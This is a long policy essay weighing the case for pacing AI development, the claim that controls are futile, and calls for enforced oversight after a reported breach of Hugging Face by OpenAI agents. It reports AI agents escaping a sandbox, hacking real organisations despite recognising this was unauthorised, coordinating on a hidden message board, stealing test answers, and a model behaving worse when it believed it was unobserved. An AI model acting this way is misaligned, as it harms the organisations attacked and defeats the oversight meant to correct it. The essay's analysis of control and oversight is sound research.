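The January essay did not treat the speed of AI development as completely fixed. Amodei also wrote that there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be warranted, if stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger emerged. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay, asked whether such evidence might also cause China to stop. The question is fair, because the claim that authoritarian governments would keep developing AI rests on the assumption that nothing they learn about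 it will frighten them.

### The call to slow down

By June, Anthropic was also asking for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work together. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came in a post by Jack Clark, another of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They were concerned that AI might soon design its own successors without human involvement. Claude was already writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*.

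Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, after the summer's incidents. A few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit the industry and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that attack, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also says every leading company should act as though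 the incident had happened to it, and rejects the view that OpenAI was simply careless.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
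3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

Altman and Musk both responded the same day. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". Musk's full reply was "Dario is right".

This looks like good evidence that coordinating to limit AI is not as hopelessly difficult as people often assume, as Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had suggested five months earlier. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observed that four of the people supposedly trapped in the arms race, Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had all said that AI posed a huge risk, and she asked what exactly was stopping them. In September three of the four agreed in public within a day. Agreeing on a slower pace is harder, and Amodei says that some useful forms of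 coordination between companies face legal obstacles and will need government support.

Amodei has partly abandoned the premise that slowing is impossible. In January he ruled out both stopping and substantial slowing. By September he was calling for slowing, but he still rules out stopping. The September essay says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

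Amodei also kept his condition about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points to a passage in the September essay where Amodei allows the democracies to slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he warns, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. This is the same buffer he described in January, but he is now much more willing to use it.

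The American lead over China may be too small to provide the delay Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones. If the gap is closer to several months than to two years, American companies cannot slow down for as long as Amodei wants without falling behind. They would need export controls to widen the lead or an agreement that includes China. The plan would then depend heavily on the third step, which he treats as uncertain.

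Altman's email relied on inevitability alone, but Amodei also argues that a pause would be "undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed the last of these. His argument therefore also depends on careful developers being able to make AI safe, which can't be established by showing that nobody can prevent AI.

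### Staying ahead

The careful developer is useful as a leader only if it can stay ahead while being careful. Testing, monitoring and holding back a model all take time, and a rival that skips them saves that time.

The relevant lead is over the least careful rival, which need not be Chinese. An American company with lower standards could be a few weeks behind. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for alignment research when it most needs it. This forecast could be wrong, but a lead of several months would not be much better if alignment takes years.

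Amodei concedes in the November essay that trying to lead also speeds up the whole field. He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are affordable and puts pressure on others to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He writes that this strategy works better from first place.

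This argument is more modest than Altman's. It requires only that Anthropic's example do enough good to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI development, not that Anthropic finish first. That balance is very hard to measure. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company is still racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so in his view the safety improvements don't justify the faster race. The disagreement comes down to how good the best current safety practices are.

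The argument is also suspiciously convenient for a commercially successful developer. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also rejects the argument's starting premise, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

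A national lead could also provoke rival countries. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Critch's worry about frightened rivals applies here, and a promise to use the lead gently may not reassure them.

### Knowing whether the system is aligned

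Even if the careful developer stays ahead, it still has to know whether its system is aligned. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, treats progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint in building more capable systems as separate requirements. He discusses the third in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Separating the first two is useful because a company can get better at training its models without getting better at telling when the training has failed.

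In his January essay, Amodei acknowledged that a model may behave better in tests than after release. Anthropic tests its models before releasing them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of the alignment evaluations. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Amodei hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would reveal problems that tests miss. He was optimistic overall, and thought it realistic for Anthropic to train Claude during 2026 so that it almost never went against the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants it to have.

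The incidents at Anthropic test this premise better than the more dramatic one at OpenAI, because Anthropic most clearly presents itself as the careful developer. It publicly withdrew its first explanation of why Claude had attacked real organisations, as a careful company should. But it had misread the model despite having built it and having full access to the transcripts. It also had real intrusions to investigate, whereas a company deciding whether to trust a much more powerful system would have to get the answer right before anything went wrong.

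### Other people's unaligned AI

Otto Barten, founder of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that even if the first two premises hold, aligning one AI does not stop others from building unaligned ones. The careful developer can publish its methods but can't make anyone use them, and some builders will find them too expensive or see no danger. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act starts from the same problem.

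The race to the top partly answers this, because there will be fewer unaligned systems if good practices spread. But they spread through recruits, customers and the press, and a military project or a group working from downloaded weights may care about none of these. Amodei wrote in January that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices, and that he saw legislation as the only solution. His November essay outlines a law with outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. On this point he has moved away from the pure form of the argument, because he does not expect careful building to be enough.

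In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines whether aligned AI could defend everyone. He supposes that somebody has found a way to keep AGI under control, but that other people later make AGIs that are out of control. He is mostly pessimistic about what the controlled AGIs could do about the uncontrolled ones.

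One of his reasons is that destruction is often easier than protection. Whoever releases a new disease needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect people all over the world. The defending AI's owners will also want it to obey the law, respect other people's property and ask permission before doing anything drastic, while an out-of-control AGI has no such constraints. Owners who are not completely sure that their AI is aligned will restrict it even more. The measures most likely to work, such as policing what other people do with their computers, are also the ones that governments and the public are least likely to allow.

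The best reply is that the defenders would have a head start. If the careful developer is first, its AI will be in wide use by the time a careless rival finishes building one, and banks, hospitals, power companies and governments will already have used it to look for weaknesses in their systems. The rival's AI will be weaker, have fewer computers to run on, and face a very large number of stronger models. The defence consists of ordinary precautions by many owners, so nobody has to destroy the rival's hardware or defeat it all at once. Amodei relies on something like this when he writes in November that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Hugging Face's experience in July offers modest support, since its own AI helped it to detect and analyse the intruders.

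This reply is strong for computer security, where defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it and most attacks that succeed are survivable. Its strength also depends on how long the lead is. A lead of a few weeks would be too short for one hospital to install the new defences, let alone all of them.

The argument is much weaker where attackers have a lasting advantage. Amodei wrote in January that good AIs might not always be able to defend against bad ones, because even a small number of misaligned systems could use technologies that favour attack. Since companies share training methods, the defenders might also be misaligned in the same way. Biology worried him most, partly because biological attacks are so hard to defend against. A weaker AI that arrives two years late could still help someone make a pathogen, and better AI elsewhere would not make people immune to it. Vaccines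 and air filtration would help if they were ready in time. Otherwise, somebody has to keep that AI from being built or used, which requires either enforceable limits on other developers or something close to the pivotal act that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

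## The argument that controls are futile and policy should turn to defence

Amodei wants careful developers to lead, but he also wants laws to restrain the careless ones. Other people doubt that any such law could work. They think AI will spread whatever governments do, so governments should stop trying to control it and instead help people defend themselves.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Bruce Schneier made the clearest case that controls are futile and policy should turn to defence. Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, wrote the essay for the magazine Foreign Policy after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and posted it on his website on August 3, 2026. He calls five ways of controlling AI futile: restricting models to selected users, imposing export controls on models and chips, making models refuse certain requests, adding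 kill switches, and pausing research.

### From genies to futility

Schneier's argument in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), an essay based on a talk he gave to a hacker conference in August, begins with what he calls genie behaviour. A genie grants your wish in a way you didn't want, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold. Schneier thinks AI models do the same because people never state their goals completely. He describes a researcher who tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. You don't have to tell a person who is getting you coffee not to snatch a cup from a stranger. OpenAI could tell its models that stealing the answers to a test doesn't count, but Schneier expects a clever model to find something else nobody thought to forbid.

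Schneier then argues that no company has these abilities to itself. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and directs its work. He says that smaller, cheaper models can match the leading ones if they have better harnesses, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, rivals the best American models. He puts any American lead at a few months.

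He argues that most controls apply in only one country, that most do nothing about models people run on their own computers, and that all of them ignore how fast developers around the world are advancing. He says controls also hurt the people who defend computer systems. He wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models that are very good at hacking, because defenders need them.

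These reasons count much more against some of the five controls than others. If one model refuses to plan an attack, an attacker can switch to a model that will. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse too, but anyone who has the weights can often remove that training cheaply. A kill switch doesn't work on a downloaded copy, but it can stop a model running on its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's agents were in July. OpenAI shut down and locked away the research model behind most of the attack, and could have done so earlier if the right people had noticed what was happening.

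Although chip export controls are national laws, they are meant to affect what other countries can build. Schneier is right that a pause in one country would let others catch up, but locally run models are not much of a threat to a pause, because someone who runs Kimi K3 at home is not training a more capable successor.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, from rules aimed at whatever the most advanced developers are doing. Preventing a fixed capability from spreading gets harder every year because the capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. The most advanced developers still need enormous computing clusters, so governments have a better chance of finding them and restricting what they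 do. Toner writes that chip controls are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement but could realistically reduce the number of groups able to build those clusters.

Schneier's technical argument is therefore a good one against access limits and refusals. To argue against chip controls and a pause, he has to rely on how fast AI is developing abroad and how hard it is to get governments to agree.

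### What the breach contributes

The July breach supports Schneier's comparison to genies, but only partly fits it. Schneier writes that the model stole the answers because it didn't understand how this differed from solving the problems. But some of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied had written that the attack was probably unauthorised. This suggests they had a fair idea of the rule they were breaking, and that more complete instructions might not have stopped them. That makes the models more worrying than Schneier's genies, but it doesn't affect whether a law could restrain the companies that build them.

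The claim that controls are futile depends on diffusion and politics, and the breach is evidence of neither. People could still have downloaded Kimi K3 if OpenAI's sandbox had held, and American law would still not have applied abroad. If the sandbox had failed exactly as it did but no other developer had been within ten years of OpenAI, the breach would have been a strong reason to control OpenAI. The breach does show why control would be worth having. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), published four days after Schneier posted his essay, draws the opposite lesson from the same incident and recommends stronger federal oversight.

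Schneier had reached most of his conclusion before the breach. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. On June 9 it released Fable, a more restricted version, to the public. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it cut off everyone. Schneier responded in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that a ban would at best delay the problem for a short while, because other leading models were at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year.

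Fable was back in use by his next essay, in which he complains that it refused to edit the text because of the topic. The Fable order is better evidence for his view than the breach, because it was an attempt at control. It locked out the Americans it was meant to spare and did nothing about Chinese models. But a hurried order against one product is easy to criticise, and its failure is weak evidence of how a well-prepared rule would work.

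### Why not try anyway

To conclude that governments and companies should abandon controls, Schneier needs to assume both that controls won't work and that they make defenders weaker. If refusals stop only the laziest attackers but do no harm, a developer might as well keep them.

His example is the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company first tried to use leading commercial AI models to work out what the intruders had done. According to its disclosure, this meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and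 keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Schneier says that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, names only Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Either way, a safeguard meant to hinder attackers hindered a victim. The attacking models did not face the same restriction because OpenAI had weakened their refusals for the test.

People with other reasons to dislike restrictions took up the story at once. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will perform just makes America less competitive. She also quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, as saying that they had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".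 In its own disclosure, the company is more cautious than either man and says explicitly that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before they need it.

By July 21, OpenAI (2026) had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' hacking abilities. Schneier had guessed that the company was probably excluded from such schemes because of its French origins. Its quick admission suggests that the problem was at least partly who had been approved, which a developer can fix without removing the limits for everyone. But admission after a break-in is late. A small hospital is unlikely to have applied in advance, and it wouldn't have Hugging Face's staff or hardware to fall back on.

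Schneier's claims here are in some tension. If an equally good model can always be downloaded, blocking the American ones should hinder defenders about as little as it hinders attackers. He can answer that attackers choose when to strike and can prepare their tools beforehand, while defenders find out in the middle of an emergency that theirs won't work. This is a good answer, but it means the harm depends on how well defenders have prepared.

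In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models, which some people propose, would have made things worse by leaving Hugging Face with only the models that refused. He says the United States is well behind many other countries in regulating privacy, cybersecurity and AI, and he doesn't conclude that regulation is hopeless.

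So the premise that controls weaken defenders has support, but only for controls that take useful models away from them. A national pause might also weaken them, since they would be stuck with today's models while attackers abroad got better ones. But defenders lose nothing if a developer can switch off its own agents or has to report that they have escaped. For controls like these, Schneier would have to show that attempting them does some other harm.

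His remedy also brings back the problem he started with. He says the models are genies, and that nobody can make them better at defence without making them better at attack. If so, giving every defender the most capable ones means running many more genies inside banks, hospitals and power companies. Defenders may still be better off with them. But the danger in July was AI that attacks on its own initiative, and equipping defenders better does more to stop such attacks than to keep AI from starting them.

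### What Schneier thinks about regulation

*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), a short notice of Schneier's essay from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarises it as "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense." Schneier is more reluctant in the essay itself, and he does not oppose regulation as such. He says that regulation would need to be global, "which feels like an impossible prospect in today's world", and that the AI companies' money will neuter even national rules in the United States. He recommends defence because of these obstacles and the lack of any international consensus. If a consensus emerged, much of his reason for giving up on controls would go away.

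In June he had been more openly regretful. He wrote that the delay from a ban might be useful if people spent the time deciding together what to do. In his view, AI was a problem for the whole species, but no institution could act on the species' behalf. He wanted governments to fund open models and harnesses as a public alternative to the companies' products, so that everyone could see the trade-offs between capability and safety.

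He has also kept arguing for laws. In December 2025, he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders opposed an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025). In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), published after the 2026 midterm elections, they urged Democrats to restrain the big technology companies, build AI that works for everyone and give people a say in where it is used. They would, for example, make data centre developers match their power use with new clean energy and sign enforceable agreements with the towns that host them.

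Rules about electricity and corporate power are consistent with the claim that nobody can contain a model's hacking ability, but they fit poorly with his remark about money. Schneier and Sanders cite a poll in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI, and they expect politicians to act on that demand against the companies' wishes. If politicians can do that for data centres, it is not obvious why they couldn't do it for the testing of dangerous models.

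Schneier's most important claim is that an international agreement would be impossible, and he gives almost no argument for it beyond his feeling that it is so. He may well be right. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during the Cold War, but missile silos are easier to count than copies of a model. An agreement about AI would be easier to check if it covered the largest computing clusters and left out downloaded models. Schneier doesn't discuss whether such a narrow agreement would also be impossible.

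### The claim that technology can't be steered

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make a much broader version of the argument and are pleased with its conclusion. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Two inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and cities laid out in grids when they met, after more than 10,000 years apart. The founders infer that once the ingredients for a technology exist, somebody will soon make it.

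They then consider technologies that people seem to have refused. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the attempt collapsed within five years. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. AI offers a large advantage quickly, so they expect that efforts to prevent it will fail.

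Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company with a different aim, answered Mechanize point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, which counts against the theory that similar societies end up with the same technologies. His more serious objection is that nothing could prove the theory wrong. If people hold a technology back, Mechanize can say that its advantages must not have been decisive, and if the technology arrives centuries late, Mechanize can say that it was always coming. Drago's example of people steering technology is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. He thinks people could also choose to develop defensive computer technology ahead of offensive technology. Schneier would probably doubt this, since he believes the same models provide both.

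The nuclear example is also too weak for Mechanize's argument, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years. Limiting the spread of the most dangerous AI to a similar degree would be a great success for control.

But the greatest difficulty comes from what the founders concede. They allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technology or leave that to others. If people can speed AI up, they can presumably slow it down, and most supporters of controls want to delay and regulate AI, not prevent it forever. To show that even a delay would be bad, the founders have to argue that full automation is desirable, which they do in a couple of paragraphs about cures and abundance. Keller, who is sympathetic to technological determinism, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that this half of the case has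 practically no argument behind it.

### Liberty and ignorance

Other opponents worry about what controls would do to everyone else. Ian Duncan (2026) argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* that the serious risks are cheap AI hacking of fragile infrastructure and a handful of companies using fear to lock other people out of the technology. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, and recommends policing the places where people use models, such as cloud services, over trying to deny them chips.

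Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, make this case most carefully. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that a serious attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would require ever broader restrictions. Governments would begin with the leading companies, then have to restrict open-weight models, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. The restrictions would mainly burden people who had done nothing wrong. The United States once opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing encryption software, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

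Controls can be futile and still threaten liberty. They can fail to stop criminals, who download a foreign model, while binding universities and small companies, which obey the law. A government whose controls fail is also tempted to try something harsher.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They point out that the internet became safer because companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and got better at issuing fixes, not because anyone restricted access to computers. Defenders could also freely use automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person can. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures are also restrictions, but on the materials for an attack rather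 than on AI.

Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the US government is bad at all of these. This is the hardest problem for their view, and they suspect it is partly why restricting a few companies looks so attractive. Schneier's argument has the same problem, because a political system too broken to control half a dozen AI developers may also be unable to secure thousands of hospitals and water companies. Some defence will happen without the government, because companies want to protect themselves, but the weakest targets are the least able to pay for it.

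An older argument is that regulators don't know enough. *Becoming ungovernable* (2023), in the Washington Examiner, reprints an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. It argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, that guarding against every risk would be ruinously expensive, and that politicians would end up choosing the risks that suited them and their supporters. This was a reasonable warning in 2023 against detailed rules for imaginary dangers, but it is less persuasive about AI agents breaking into companies, which has now happened. Ignorance is also a problem for defenders, who have to decide what to protect first, and it is a reason to require developers to tell outsiders what their systems are doing.

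### Settling for partial control

Many people who accept that AI will spread do not conclude that controls are useless. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. But they proposed adaptation as a complement to these limits, not a replacement.

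Toner explains how controls and defence can work together. She agrees that trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom. But she says many supporters of open models make this objection without addressing the danger. She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares its defences. Modest restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, lengthen the buffer.

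This is the most damaging reply to Schneier's August essay, because one can make it while accepting nearly all of his facts. A lead of a few months is useless for permanent control, but it can give defenders time to repair a lot of software. Schneier partly accepted this in June, but in August he wrote as though controls that eventually fail achieve nothing.

Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to do much good. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of problem. The argument for turning to defence is strongest when people misuse AI, which makes it an odd conclusion to draw from an incident in which nobody had told the AI to attack Hugging Face.

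Dean Ball, another policy researcher, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that absolute control over all AI development is not achievable and that the aim should be "a modicum of order". He would focus governance on the leading companies at the frontier, because new dangers tend to appear there first and a government can keep track of the few firms involved. Private bodies licensed by the government would set and check safety standards. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with their models.

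A voluntary scheme will tend to miss careless developers, who may prefer to risk the lawsuits. It also does nothing about foreign developers, and Ball admits that he has no clear answer for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. He can reply that an incomplete scheme is still worth having if it brings order to the companies most likely to build something new and dangerous. That is right, but the scheme would not protect against everyone else.

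Anna August, who audits AI systems, goes further than Ball and would make the rules compulsory. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), she doubts that a pause will come, because no company or country can risk stopping first. But she thinks governments can require developers to register their most advanced models, report incidents by a legal deadline and let independent auditors into their test environments. These requirements don't depend on every country agreeing. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents by themselves, though an auditor might have asked about the message board in May.

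### Defeatism

Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, thinks the talk of futility is part of the problem. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) describes a circle of excuses in which AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say they can't stop because of China. He agrees that the development of AI can't be undone. But he lists rules that would still help, such as standard safety tests before release and compulsory incident reports, and says that just because they won't solve every problem is no reason "to not even try".

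His complaint is partly that people who profit from AI have an interest in believing that nobody can restrain it, and Drago similarly says that inevitability relieves them of blame. That may be true of some who call controls futile, but it doesn't make them wrong, and it hardly applies to Schneier, who wants AI companies to have less power.

The better form of the objection is that predicting failure can help cause it. An agreement between countries depends on what each expects the others to do. One of the central questions in The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, an attack on Senator Sanders's proposed pause, is why China would ever agree to one. If American officials assume that it wouldn't, they won't make a serious offer, and Chinese officials will see no sign that the Americans would stop either. Each side can then point to the other as proof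 that it was right. Voters and legislators are also unlikely to spend years on a law that respected experts have told them is pointless.

This works only for the political half of the futility argument. Kimi K3 is already on people's computers, and optimism won't remove it. Schneier could also say that false hope does harm too, for example if a hospital delays securing its systems because it expects a treaty to protect it. But he can tell the hospital to hurry without telling governments that a treaty is impossible. When he wrote, one of the main obstacles to any global agreement was that his own government didn't want one. In September Trump argued against regulating AI during his visit to the United Nations, and he had recently called the idea of robots taking over a hoax. That policy is a serious obstacle, but governments sometimes change their policies when enough people tell them to.

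## The argument that isolation failed because nothing enforced it

Supporters of binding rules say that isolation failed because nothing enforced it, and that governments should therefore enforce it. Some people conclude from the same history that only a pivotal act can help, and others that controls are futile. Both groups assume that because developers did not restrain themselves, nobody can restrain them, and supporters of binding rules reject that inference.

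### A test of voluntary conduct

When companies began connecting their models to the web, no law required them to keep any model isolated. No inspector checked whether they did, and they faced no set penalty if they stopped. Ordinary hacking and negligence law still applied, but it mostly works after somebody has been hurt.

Little had changed by July 2026. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that most governments had been unwilling to make safeguards mandatory for developers of advanced AI. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to their models before release, but explicitly ruled out treating this as a licensing requirement. Peter Wallich, who used to work at AISI, told the reporters that most existing AI regulation did not cover models that companies use internally,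 as OpenAI was doing in July.

The history of containment is therefore poor evidence about whether enforcement would work. A law with inspections and penalties might keep dangerous models isolated, or companies might get around any such law. Without one, companies would connect their products for commercial reasons in either case, so the history from 2021 to 2026 would be much the same.

The failure of isolation is much better evidence about voluntary promises than about enforced rules. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. According to *Do not accept*, a campaign website from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Anthropic dropped that commitment to pause in 2026, saying a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. The campaign is not neutral,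 but if it reports the reason correctly, Anthropic was explaining why it would not pause alone, which leaves open whether it would pause if its rivals had to.

None of this shows that enforcement would have worked, because a company required by law to build a secure sandbox still has to know how to build one.

### Looking inside the companies

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, published a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July incident, Helen Toner (2026) points out that the public knew about the attack only because the two companies chose to reveal it. She says that no current policy on the most advanced models would have required them to tell even a government agency. The Trump administration had, in practice, begun to require safety tests before companies widely released their leading models, but a test tied to release does not cover what a company does with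 a model beforehand.

Toner would start by making internal use visible. Companies could run the existing pre-release tests on their best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, she would borrow from other industries whose internal work can endanger outsiders. Large banks have resident examiners, regulators who work inside the bank's offices. Laboratories must take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials, and companies in several industries must report accidents so that others can learn from them.

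Blaine Dillingham, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in the week of the disclosure. In *Control Failure*, he observes that the containment failed inside a lab during internal testing, which almost no law is designed to cover. He wants Congress to require continuous monitoring of the companies by independent experts.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, already proposed something similar. A federal centre would license private auditors, who would have access to developers' internal systems and report to the government. But the auditors would visit only twice a year unless the centre's director later decided otherwise. Dillingham considers twice a year far too seldom when AI improves so quickly.

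The timing of the July incident supports him. Only about two months passed between the agents' first messages to one another and the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor who came every six months could easily have missed the whole episode. Toner's quarterly tests might also have missed it, and capability tests would not necessarily reveal that agents had set up a message board. A duty to report incidents might have helped more, because one of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May.

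Dillingham also explains why he doesn't expect companies to do this unprompted. They think they are in a race worth trillions of dollars, and they see money spent on controlling AI as money taken from making it more capable. A rule would therefore have to outweigh what a company gains by breaking it. If breaking the rule is worth *G* to a company, inspectors catch violations with probability *q*, and the penalty is *P*, the company has a financial reason to comply only if *q* × *P* is greater than *G*. Without inspections, *q* is close to zero. If *G* is in the billions, a fine of a few million dollars is too small even if inspectors catch every violation. The power to shut down a training run would give a regulator a much stronger deterrent.

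Neither writer thinks oversight is enough. Toner says the world's best scientists and engineers don't know how to prevent incidents like this one, and Dillingham wants the government to fund AI control research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If nobody knows how to contain a model reliably, a company that has to guarantee containment can comply only by not building the model, which is roughly what MIRI now wants governments to require.

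### MIRI's change of strategy

The people best known for arguing that safety needs a decisive act now spend much of their time calling for an international agreement. They had changed course before. When Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

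By December 2020, Soares was writing that MIRI's latest programme of alignment research had "largely failed". On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new strategy of "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the post began by saying that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* two months later.

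MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained its next change in its 2024 strategy statement. Since 2023, the institute's first objective had been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that such an agreement was so obviously difficult to get and enforce that, until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution". It had since become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that it could persuade the public and policymakers.

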